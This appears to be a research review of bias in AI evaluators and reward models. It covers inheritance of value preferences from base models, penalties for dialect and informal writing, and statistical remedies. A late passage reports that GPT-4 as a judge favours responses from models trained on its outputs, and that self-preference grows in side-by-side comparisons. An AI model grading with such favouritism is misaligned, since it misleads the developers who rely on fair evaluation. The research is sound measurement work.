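| Who scored the pairs (invented data) | Mean gap | SD of the gaps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
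| Evaluator with Reddit training | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.13 to 0.47 |
| Human raters | 0.02 | 0.70 | −0.08 to 0.12 |
| Same evaluator without Reddit training | 0.25 | 1.10 | 0.10 to 0.40 |

The raters find the two versions about equally good, and the narrow interval is evidence that any difference is small. The evaluator with Reddit training scores the casual versions 0.30 points higher, or 0.28 after subtracting the human gap, so it does penalise formal text. But without Reddit training, the same evaluator still scores them 0.25 points higher, so Reddit accounts for only 0.05 of the penalty. If the difference between the two evaluators' gaps has a standard deviation of 0.90 across pairs, the interval for Reddit's contribution runs from −0.07 to 0.17, which includes zero.

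Keeping only the pairs that raters scored exactly equal could make a fair evaluator look biased, as in the regression on human scores, because many ties happen by chance when ratings are noisy. Keeping all the pairs and subtracting the average human gap avoids this.

Raw gaps also can't be compared between evaluators that use different scales. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports average absolute gaps of 26.975 for one reward model and 0.002 for another in a test of occupational bias, a difference due largely to their scales. One solution is to divide the mean gap by the standard deviation, which gives 0.30/1.20 = 0.25 in the invented example. Another is to report how often the casual version gets the higher score.

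*Rejected Dialects* (2025) and *The Dialect Tax* (2026) used paired tests on reward models to study dialect. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that general language models used as graders penalised informal wording most heavily, the opposite of what the social-media hypothesis predicts.

### What do Reddit votes reward?

Park, Li and colleagues' *ValueScope* (2024) contains the closest thing to a register-matched test of an evaluator trained on Reddit. They fine-tuned DialogRPT separately for each of 13 Reddit communities to predict a comment's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) from its text, the post's title and the time. Given two comments, the predictors picked the one with more net votes 73.9% of the time on average.

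The researchers then had Llama 3 8B rewrite comments at five levels of formality while keeping the content the same, for example by changing "ty!" to "thank you". The study also varied other qualities, such as politeness and humour, and automatic filters removed about a third of all the rewrites. For the formality rewrites that remained, the researchers compared the change in formality with the change in predicted votes.

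In the three politics communities, an evaluator trained on Reddit penalised casual text but not formal text. It predicted nearly the same score for formal and neutral versions, but the score fell steeply as comments became more casual. Park and colleagues note that this agrees with the communities' rules, which encourage serious discussion.

The result doesn't show a bias against casual writing, because people did not rate the versions as equally good. Three annotators familiar with the communities checked 65 pairs of original and rewritten comments from across the study. They found the original suitable for posting in 91.0% of ratings and the rewrite in 71.3%. If Llama's casual versions were especially awkward, the predictors may have been right to score them lower. The predictors also had extra training on each community's votes, so it is impossible to tell how the original DialogRPT would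 have scored the same comments.

Other evidence on Reddit preferences points the opposite way. *What's In My Human Feedback?* analysed seven datasets of human preferences and found that Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while annotators for the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disliked them. Both findings about Reddit can be true, because a joke that does well in one Reddit community may break the rules of another. What an evaluator learns from Reddit votes would then depend on which communities supplied them.

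Whether a reward model trained on the Reddit preferences counts as biased against formal text also depends on whether we judge it by the ratings of the Reddit users or of the HH-RLHF annotators.

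## How much of a reward model's preference comes from its base model?

Evaluators trained on Twitter or Reddit differ from other evaluators in too many ways to isolate the effect of their pretraining text. Reward models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train two base models on the same human preferences with the same settings and check whether the resulting reward models still differ. Christian and colleagues did this in January 2026 and found that a difference between the base models persisted after training, although it usually shrank with more preference data. Their test concerned values such as love and freedom, so it is only indirect evidence about style.

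### Scoring every one-word answer

The method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier paper by much the same group, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They took a question that invites a very short answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by score. Gemma 2 has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, foreign words, emoji and bits of computer code. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer.

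They applied this to ten reward models that ranked well on RewardBench, a leaderboard that tests how often a reward model prefers the better response. Four of the ten started from Gemma 2 and six from versions of Llama 3. For each pair of reward models, they calculated Kendall's tau between the two token rankings, then tested what predicted a high tau. Sharing a base model explained about 27% of the variance in tau.

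The 27% figure measures how much better one can predict the similarity of two reward models' rankings by knowing whether they share a base model, not the share of a reward model's preferences that comes from its base model. When the analysis also included closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard, closeness had a coefficient of 0.69 and shared base model only 0.05. But leaderboard position is tied to the base model, since the three large Gemma models ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th while the Llama models all ranked between 10th and 20th. With only ten reward models, a regression can't cleanly separate the two factors.

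### Achievement and attachment

For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues retested the same ten reward models with more questions and a way to classify the answers. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. They used 263 words as answers, taken from lists compiled by psychologists for two broad kinds of value. "Agency" covers individual goals (such as "success" and "skills"), and "communion" covers relationships (such as "love" and "friends").

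When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If both groups follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

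Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had an average of 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words.

The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. A model that gave agency words high scores merely because they were familiar would have done so for either question. A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, reversed less consistently. The difference for care words reversed as expected, but the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity words went in the same direction for the best and the worst thing. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher both times. That looks more like a general tendency to give certain words high scores than a difference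 in values.

The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the 54 questions are close paraphrases of one another and the ten reward models come from five developers. Model size could account for part of the gap, since three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Working back to the original models

If the reward models inherited the difference, it should already exist in the language models they started from. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, but the pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. They found this both in the instruction-tuned versions, which the developers had trained to answer users, and in the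 versions that had only been pretrained.

They then compared the models across the whole shared vocabulary, using what they call an implicit reward. The idea comes from the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a language model to earn a high reward r while penalising it for moving too far from where it started. The ideal result is

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

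where π₁(y|x) is the probability of answer y to question x before training, π₂(y|x) is the probability afterwards, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) is the same for every answer to a given question. The formula works for any two models, including two that have nothing to do with each other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Nobody carried out such training. The implicit reward is simply a way to list the answers on which the two models differ most.

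The raw formula has a practical problem, because a ratio can be huge even when both probabilities are negligible. Suppose a fragment of code has a probability of 10⁻¹² in Gemma and 10⁻⁹ in Llama. The logarithm of the ratio is 6.9. If "Freedom" rises from 5% to 40%, the logarithm is only 2.1, although this is the difference that a user would notice. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

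score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the probability in the first model and q the probability in the second. "Freedom" now gets 0.47 and the code fragment about 0.000000003.

To test the weighted score, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and compared it with the original. The score ranked all ten words at the top. Some of the seven other formulas they tried did this too, but with the weighted score, swapping the two models reverses the ranking.

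In a comparison of the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, above only the double asterisk that produces bold type in markdown. Gemma's strongest tendency relative to Llama was therefore in formatting, at least in this small model. That tendency almost vanished in larger versions of Gemma, but the difference in values persisted. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

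### Same preferences, different base models

The public reward models differ in size and training as well as base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on the Skywork dataset, which has about 77,000 preferences, and other pairs on samples of 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

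In the Skywork run, the researchers saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the exhaustive token search. The gap was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the first four. Both models' rankings of agency and communion words then levelled off, and the gap remained when training ended at step 9,578. The two models moved toward each other. Gemma's scores rose for agency words such as "choice" and fell for communion words such as "neighbors", while Llama's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

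| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama, trained on Skywork | 77,000 | Narrowed early, then levelled off |
| Gemma and Llama, trained on Unified Feedback | 13,000 to 106,000 | Smaller with more data; about 100,000 pairs needed to offset it |
| Qwen and Llama, trained on either dataset | 13,000 to 106,000 | Remained, even with the most data |
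| Two public models based on Gemma and Llama | More than 630,000 | Remained large |

The choice of dataset made little difference, but the amount of data mattered. More data also meant more training steps, since every model went through its data twice. In the Skywork run, the gap stopped narrowing well before training ended, which suggests that extra steps alone wouldn't have been enough.

The Qwen result is the main reason to doubt that 100,000 preferences would be enough in general. The reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the one built on Gemma. In the Skywork run, its gap with Llama did not narrow and may have widened. The result for the two public models is harder to interpret because their developers used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which could also preserve its values.

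The researchers also trained their own models with low-rank adaptation, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small set of adjustments. Updating all the weights might have erased more of the difference, but they did not test this.

### Is the inherited preference a bias?

Preference data cover only a small part of what a reward model may have to score. Elsewhere, the model has to extrapolate, and its base model influences how. Two reward models can therefore agree on nearly every pair in their training data but disagree on whether "Love" or "Freedom" is a better answer to what the greatest thing ever is, because the annotators may never have compared anything similar.

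If two reward models trained on the same preference data rank the same words differently, the data alone can't explain both rankings. The difference is good evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. The 2026 study has no human ratings of the answers, so it doesn't show whether these preferences bias scores away from human ratings.

The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues compared ten reward models' rankings of things, people and concepts with an approximate human standard. The human ranking came from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of these items. The average tau between the models' rankings and the users' ranking was 0.29, compared with 0.55 between pairs of reward models. Users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional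 love" first.

All ten reward models, whatever their base, therefore share preferences that these users don't. Comparing Gemma with Llama would miss any preference the two share. However, the users are a poor sample of people in general, and they answered a different question from the models. The site showed them pictures and asked which of two items they ranked higher.

### How much of the effect is pretraining?

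The controlled runs show that the base model causes the gap, but they don't isolate the effect of its pretraining text. Gemma and Llama also differ in architecture, vocabulary and the later training that taught them to follow instructions. The reward models started from versions that had already had this later training, and all 21 comparisons of "Love" and "Freedom" used such versions too. The evidence that the difference goes back to pretraining is consistent with the other results, but it comes from one pair of small models and 82 nouns, which is a narrow basis for a claim about pretraining in general.

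Training after pretraining can also affect a reward model's accuracy. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 different chat models on the same preference data and measured their accuracy on RewardBench. Within groups of similar size, the best base model beat the Llama 3 model by 3% to 14%. A reward model trained from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9, while one trained from a version that another group had fine-tuned on example responses scored 84.2. That fine-tuning made about as much difference as choosing another model family. However, fine-tuning could improve a reward model's accuracy without changing its values.

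*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) comes closer to separating the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning, using the language model Olmo 3 7B. It examines questions to which the model keeps giving the same answer, and calls a bias deep if it survives when the question is reworded. The deeper a bias was after fine-tuning, the more often the model's answer matched the one it had preferred after pretraining. Shallower biases more often involved new answers that came from the fine-tuning examples. But in the case studies of deep biases, the fine-tuning data also contained examples that reinforced the old answer. A preference can therefore persist because later training reinforces it, not only because that training is too weak to remove it.

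None of this shows which pretraining text is responsible. Llama's preference for "Freedom" might come from its mix of websites, books and code, or from something unrelated to the text. A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models on different text, then give both the same preference training. Ahrabian and colleagues instead estimated what text each model family was pretrained on and used the estimates to predict reward-model accuracy. The estimates reduced the prediction error by only 1.5%.

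### Does style carry over in the same way?

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models may not inherit stylistic preferences from their base models. They write that training on human feedback deals effectively with style and tone, but that values persist. Their experiments don't test this contrast, and there are reasons to expect reward models to inherit some stylistic preferences.

Christian and colleagues (2025) found that eight of the ten reward models gave higher scores to more common English words as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Positive words tend to be common, which could explain this, but the effect remained in five models after the researchers accounted for how positive each word was. When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, it remained in eight. A reward model has no obvious reason to prefer common words, and the researchers suspect that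 the preference comes from pretraining, where common words are the most probable. This influence could also lower the scores of longer responses with unusual vocabulary, but one-word answers can't show whether it does.

Tone provides more evidence. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how models balance honesty and kindness. In one scenario, someone has baked a cake and asks an expert for an opinion. The model is told how many stars the expert would really give the cake and chooses which of eight phrases the expert would say. From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind.

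Researchers trained versions of Qwen and Llama on two preference datasets with two training methods, for eight combinations in total. When the dataset and method were the same, Qwen always gave more weight to being informative than Llama did. The choice of dataset shifted both models but did not make them converge, and most of the change occurred in the first quarter of training. The exception was the mixture of honesty and kindness that the models projected, which ended up about the same in all four combinations trained using a separate reward model. Because the study tested language models that generate answers, not reward models, it supports the general pattern but does not show that reward models inherit a preference for blunt or polite text.

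Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style in reward models directly. They took 4,800 responses from 24 language models and asked how typical each one was of ten particular models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For a model m, the measure is

(log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same figure under the other nine models).

A high value means the text is more predictable to m than to the other models. Comparing models in this way removes some of the general effect of predictable writing. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this measure and the scores from five reward models.

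The correlations were weak, averaging between 0.08 and 0.12 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Three of the reward models had the same developer and training procedure but different base models. They were about equally sensitive to model-specific style, with averages of 0.11 for the one based on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Qwen3 8B and 0.12 for Qwen3 0.6B. These averages ignore the sign of each correlation, so they don't show whether each reward model favours the style of its own base.

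The study also does not hold quality fixed. A response typical of a recent Qwen model may be better than one typical of Llama 2, in which case a fair reward model would also show a correlation. The correlations persisted when the researchers used only newer models for the comparison, so quality is less likely to be the whole explanation. Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models could also learn to favour particular styles from the preference data, which often contain responses from the same model families.

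According to Fein and colleagues, earlier work found that reward models rank responses from their own base model's line slightly higher on average. If so, a reward model could favour responses from related models, much as a language-model judge does. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning worked much less well when the reward model and the model being trained had different starting points, even if the reward model scored highly on the benchmark. A difference in style might be part of the reason, but the experiment measured only the trained models' performance on other tasks.

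## Do evaluators mark down dialect and informal writing?

Evaluators learn mostly from standard English text, so they might give lower scores to dialect and informal writing. In tests from 2025 and 2026, reward models did this consistently when software had produced the dialect text, but not when people had written it. Language models acting as graders marked down informal and non-native essays, but took off very little in mathematics or programming.

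Dialect and informality are different. A dialect has its own grammar, and people can use it formally or casually. Most of the research concerns African American Language (AAL), also called African American English. AAL speakers can leave out "is", as in "she tired".

### Seventeen reward models

*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models with 2 to 20 billion parameters. It took 1,843 non-code examples from RewardBench and converted the prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses into AAL with two programs. One applies ten grammar rules, and the other respells words to reflect pronunciation. In earlier work, AAL speakers accepted at least 91.4% of the changes made by each grammar rule. They rated the respelled texts 4.69 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

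On the original text, the reward models scored the preferred response above the rejected one 70% to 89% of the time. On the AAL version, accuracy fell for all 17 models, by 1 to 7 percentage points, averaging 4. The drop was statistically clear for 12 of them.

Some of this loss may come from the way the software treats short responses. For a prompt asking for 45 divided by 9, the software changed the preferred response to "Deh result of 45 divided ba 9 5" but left the rejected response, "22.5", unchanged. The reward model then chose the wrong number. A penalty for garbled text would be enough to cause this, because the software garbled only the correct answer.

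The researchers also compared scores for standard and AAL versions of the same text, adding 2,365 human-produced pairs. Most of these were AAL tweets with standard versions written by crowd workers, and the rest came from other online sources and transcribed speech. In the table, a positive Cohen's d means that a model gave the standard versions higher scores.

| AAL text | Models favouring standard English | Models favouring AAL | No clear preference | Range of d |
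|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted by software | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Produced by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Converted responses to an AAL prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Converted responses to a standard prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

The study doesn't report how often the standard version scored higher. If d is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and those differences are normally distributed, the standard version scored higher in about 67% to 85% of the software-made pairs.

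The mixed result for human-produced text is hard to interpret because the texts were tweets without prompts, unlike the responses that reward models usually score. The scoring method may also matter, because the three strongest preferences for AAL came from models trained with DPO. Their score measures how much DPO training raised the probability of the text, rather than being a learned rating.

The reward models hardly adapt to the user's dialect, as the last two rows show. The average d in favour of standard English was 0.57 after an AAL prompt and 0.62 after a standard one. Training a chatbot with such a reward model would probably steer it toward standard English even when users write in AAL, although the researchers didn't train a chatbot.

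Ordinary language models have a similar tendency. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), a standard continuation was more predictable to all six models than one in African American Language (AAL), even after a passage in AAL. The models varied more when they had to pick one of the two. After an AAL passage, Phi-4 picked the standard continuation 59.9% of the time, while Gemma 3 picked the AAL one 63.4% of the time.

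### Dialect or misspelling?

The software-made texts contain spellings such as "infermation" and "uploat", which look like typing errors, so a low score for them may have little to do with AAL. The researchers checked their texts with a classifier that estimates, from 0 to 1, how closely a text resembles AAL on Twitter. The preferred responses averaged 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after, while the human-produced AAL texts averaged 0.39. Topic also affects the classifier's scores, since even the standard versions of those human texts averaged 0.19. Still, the converted responses barely resembled AAL as people write it online.

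Adding more dialect features doesn't necessarily make a text more natural. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English, using a reward that rose with the number of dialect features. The training method that optimised this reward most aggressively did not produce the text that human annotators found most dialectal.

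A noise condition would help to separate a penalty for dialect from a penalty for misspelling. It adds a third version of each text, in standard English with random spelling errors. The extra penalty for dialect is then

(standard − dialect) − (standard − misspelled) = misspelled − dialect,

where each word stands for the average score of that version. Suppose a reward model gives the standard version 3.0, the misspelled one 2.5 and the dialect one 2.4. The dialect version loses 0.6 points, but misspelling alone would cost 0.5, which leaves 0.1 for the dialect.

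The result depends on how many errors the researchers add. They could match the two versions by perplexity, since evaluators may penalise any text that is hard to predict. In *The Dialect Tax*, a study from August 2026, rewriting reasoning problems in AAL typically multiplied their perplexity by 1.65, and inserting random characters at a rate of 5% multiplied it by 1.58, which suggests an error rate of about 5%.

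That study did use noise conditions when language models had to solve the problems. AAL lowered their accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, more than random errors and translation into other languages, which lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. But neither this study nor the one from 2025 had a noise condition for reward-model scores, so reward models may not show the same difference.

The two versions must also mean the same thing. In AAL, "she be working" means that she usually works, so "she is working" would be a poor match. *The Dialect Tax* checked meaning with a text-similarity model. Software-made dialect pairs scored above 0.98 and human-written AAL pairs 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. These scores rule out large changes in meaning but not small ones. Replacing random characters in the tweets gave a score of 0.956, higher than for the human-written pairs, so the measure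 also responds to wording.

Sun, Sellam and colleagues (2023), in *Dialect-robust Evaluation of Generated Text*, compared how metrics respond to changes of dialect and changes in meaning. A good metric should deduct more for a wrong meaning than for a different dialect. Sun and colleagues found that the leading metrics of the time often did the opposite.

### Single words and whole texts

*The Dialect Tax* also tested ten reward models on single words, with results that seem to contradict the 2025 study. It compared tokens found only in the dialect versions of its texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with tokens found only in the standard versions, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialects were AAL and Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. As in the work of Christian and colleagues, the models scored each token as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is. With the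 five varieties combined, every model gave dialect-only tokens higher average scores, although the difference was close to zero for one model. The average d was 0.27 in favour of the dialect tokens.

This doesn't mean the models would prefer a response in dialect. None of the four example words is a sensible answer to the question, and the two groups of tokens may differ in tone or in how common they are. In a paragraph, the score also depends on how a word fits with the text around it, so "lil" could score well alone and still lower the score of a formal explanation. A test of single words also can't measure how the models score dialect grammar, such as the omission of "is" in "she tired".

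The study's whole-text test changes only the dialect of the user's question, not that of the response. It pairs 1,200 reasoning problems in standard English and AAL with the same correct answers, and compares how each answer scores after the two versions of the question. Five reward models scored the answers higher after the standard question, three scored them higher after the AAL question, and two showed no clear difference. A lower score after the AAL question might mean that the model had trouble recognising the answer as correct.

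The result also depends on how researchers average the gaps across models. In the word-level test, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.06 to 3.97 across models, so a simple average depends mostly on the models with wide scales. For Indian English, the simple average was 0.11 points in favour of standard tokens, but one model, Skywork Gemma 27B, favoured them by 2.15 points. The other nine averaged 0.12 points in favour of Indian English tokens. When each gap is divided by the model's own standard deviation, the average for all ten is 0.03 standard deviations in favour of Indian English, which is practically no preference.

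The whole-text results by subject have the same weakness. In programming, the answers scored an average of 0.43 points higher after a standard question, while in planning they scored an average of 0.14 points higher after an AAL question. Both figures are in raw points, so a few models could account for most of either difference.

The study's statistical tests also make the word-level results look more certain than they are, because they treat 813,760 scores as independent even though all ten reward models scored the same words.

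### Informal and non-native writing

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, researchers wrote correct answers to 60 questions and made three altered versions of each. They told two language models to grade only the content and ignore grammar, informality and style. The table shows how many points out of ten the altered essays lost on average.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
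|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The version with errors serves as a rough control for noise in the text. Informal and non-native essays lost more points than essays with errors, so a dislike of mistakes probably doesn't explain the whole penalty. However, the researchers did not match the amount of change across versions, and rewriting a whole essay in slang may alter more than adding some errors does. Each figure also comes from only 20 essays, and nobody rated the altered versions to check that the arguments were still as good.

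The graders applied almost no penalty in programming. In mathematics, the only clear penalty was Qwen's deduction of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing. A grader can check a calculation regardless of style, whereas judging an essay depends more on impressions.

Non-native style without mistakes seems to matter much less. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 research papers in wording more typical of either native or non-native writers, with no grammatical errors in either version. Six language models then reviewed the papers and gave the two versions almost identical scores on average. None of the models had a statistically clear preference.

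To check that the test could detect a bias, the researchers told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style. These reviewers then gave the native version the higher score 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The rewriting was mild and left more than half of the sentences unchanged, so stronger signs of a non-native writer might still lower the score.

The evaluation format can also increase bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same AAL tweets that make up most of the human-produced pairs in *Rejected Dialects*. They asked three language models how strongly each tweet showed traits such as articulateness. When the models rated one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard versions as more articulate (d = 0.59 to 0.69). When DeepSeek-V3 rated both versions together, the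 differences between their ratings grew by an average of 52% across all the traits. Self-preference also tends to be stronger in direct comparisons. The reward models had no consistent preference on these tweets, but they scored the tweets as responses rather than rating their traits.

In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) took 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in seven dialects. GPT-4o translated them into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the translations. Ten language models then matched adjectives to the writers of the two versions, and all ten showed a bias against the dialect writers. Encyclopedia articles aren't casual writing, so informality is unlikely to be the main reason. However, Bui and colleagues asked the models about the writers, and a model with a low opinion of a writer might still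 score the text fairly.

### When is a lower score a bias?

A lower score is fair if the text does not do what the user asked, for example if it uses slang in a formal cover letter or standard English in a story requested in AAL. Sun and colleagues define dialect awareness as the ability to score a text both for its meaning and for how well it fits the requested dialect.

It is less clear which variety a model should reply in when a user writes in AAL without asking for a reply in it. Painter and colleagues argue that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, not that everyone needs one. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. A reward model that scores standard English replies higher may therefore match what some of these users want. That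 would not justify marking down a student's essay for being in AAL when the grade is supposed to depend on the argument.

In a language test, however, language quality is part of what the grader has to measure. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) notes that average essay scores on TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, differ between first-language groups partly because the groups differ in proficiency. A score gap between French and Chinese speakers would not by itself show that the grader is biased.

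Human raters may share the evaluator's preference. In *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (2026), six language-model judges and native Japanese raters all gave emails by learners of Japanese lower ratings than native rewrites with the same content. The native raters' penalty was largest for fluency. If the models and the human raters penalised the learners' emails equally, b would be zero.

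## What reduces these biases, and at what cost?

The most reliable remedy is to have people rate a random sample of each system's outputs and use those ratings to correct the evaluator's average score. This works whatever the cause of the bias, as long as the raters don't share it, but every new system needs new ratings. Cheaper remedies change the judge's instructions, the choice of judge or the way developers use metrics, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold.

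| Remedy | What has to be true | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correction with human ratings | Raters don't share the bias, and they rate a random sample | Ratings for every system |
| New instructions for the judge | The judge can set its preference aside | Longer prompts and answers |
| Calibration | The bias on earlier examples matches the bias on new ones | Suitable examples of each kind of comparison |
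| Several metrics for choosing outputs | The metrics make different mistakes | Computing time, and few unrelated metrics left for grading |
| Correction of the metric that chose the outputs | Other metrics are less distorted | Outputs made without that metric |
| A panel of judges | The judges' biases differ | A separate run for each judge |

### Correcting an average with a few human ratings

Suppose a system has produced 2,000 outputs and there is money for people to rate 200 of them. The average of the 200 ratings is unbiased but imprecise, since the sample may by chance contain too many easy inputs. Chaganty and colleagues use a metric to detect and correct this kind of luck. Their method applies control variates, a standard statistical technique for reducing noise:

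estimate = ȳ − α × (m_rated − m_all).

Here ȳ is the average human rating, m_rated is the metric's average on the rated outputs, and m_all is its average on all of the system's outputs. The slope α is the change in rating associated with a one-point increase in the metric. Its estimate is the covariance of the ratings and metric scores divided by the variance of the metric scores, both computed on the rated outputs.

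In an invented example, the 200 outputs have an average rating of 3.60 out of 5. The metric averages 0.73 on them and 0.70 on all 2,000, so the sample was slightly better than the rest. If α is 2, the estimate is 3.60 − 2 × 0.03 = 3.54.

Suppose the metric favours this system and adds 0.10 to all its scores. Both metric averages rise by 0.10, so their difference is still 0.03 and the estimate is still 3.54. If the metric is useless for this system, α will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the plain average of the ratings. A bad metric therefore saves little money but doesn't bias the result, apart from a small error in estimating α that shrinks quickly as the number of ratings grows.

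Converting a metric's scores into human ratings with one curve for all systems fails when the relationship between scores and ratings varies by system, as it does for XCOMET. Von Däniken and colleagues point out that the control-variate estimator avoids this problem because it uses only the ratings and scores of the system being evaluated.

The saving has been modest. In 2018, Chaganty and colleagues needed 7% to 13% fewer ratings for the same precision on summaries and answers to questions. They also proved that no unbiased estimator using the same metric can do better in the worst case. The number of ratings needed without the metric, divided by the number needed with it, is

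(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),

where ρ is the correlation between the metric and an output's true average rating, and γ is the noise in single ratings relative to the real variation in quality. This formula simplifies. The share of ratings saved equals r², where r is the correlation between the metric and single, noisy ratings of that system's outputs. For one question-answering system, the correlation with ROUGE-L was 0.31, which would save at most about 10%.

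Newer metrics should save more. XCOMET's correlation of 0.65 with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translations would imply a saving of 42%. But that correlation was measured across all systems, and correlations within one system are usually lower. For the story metric UNION, the correlation was 0.41 across all generators and 0.19 within them. Using the lower figure would cut the saving from 17% to 4%.

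Noise in the ratings (γ) limits how much any metric can help. For the overall quality of summaries, γ was 1, so even a perfect metric would only halve the number of ratings needed. Chaganty and colleagues reduced γ to 0.36 by having workers correct each summary and measuring how much they edited. At the same relative precision, this would take about a third fewer judgements, but each one cost $0.40 instead of $0.15, so the total cost would be about 80% higher. The amount of editing also isn't quite the same thing as quality.

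The method corrects a system's average score but not the scores of individual outputs, so it can't fix a reward model during training or a filter that discards informal text. The rated outputs must also be a random sample. For example, the ratings from WMT's 2025 competition would need further adjustment because the organisers picked the passages on which translations differed most.

### Can better instructions make a judge fairer?

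Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no effort, but it did not help in the one direct comparison of remedies for preference leakage, which Li and colleagues ran on their human-labelled pairs involving students of GPT-4. Their "error bias" is GPT-4's rate of mistakes in favour of its students minus its rate of mistakes against them.

| Change to the evaluation | Error bias (percentage points) |
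|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text first | 18.7 |
| Calibration with one correction for everything | 20.7 |
| Calibration with a separate correction for each context | 7.3 |

The warning's failure is unsurprising, since judges could not identify their students' text in an earlier test. The result for paraphrasing is more surprising, because rewriting responses to remove their style had roughly halved leakage for one pair of students. Some of the 17.8 points may not be due to favouritism, and paraphrasing wouldn't remove those. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the changes of one or two points may be due to chance.

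Both kinds of calibration use a separate set of examples to estimate how far the judge leans toward one side, then shift its later verdicts to compensate. Applying a single correction to all verdicts made the bias worse, possibly because it evened out how often the judge chose each side, which would be wrong if one side usually wrote better responses. Estimating the lean from similar comparisons worked much better, but it requires enough similar examples and knowing which systems learned from the judge, which few developers disclose.

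The figure of 7.3 doesn't prove that the calibrated judge was more accurate, because a judge that tossed a coin would make both kinds of mistake half the time and have an error bias of zero. Li and colleagues report only the error bias for these remedies, so it is unclear how many correct verdicts were lost through calibration.

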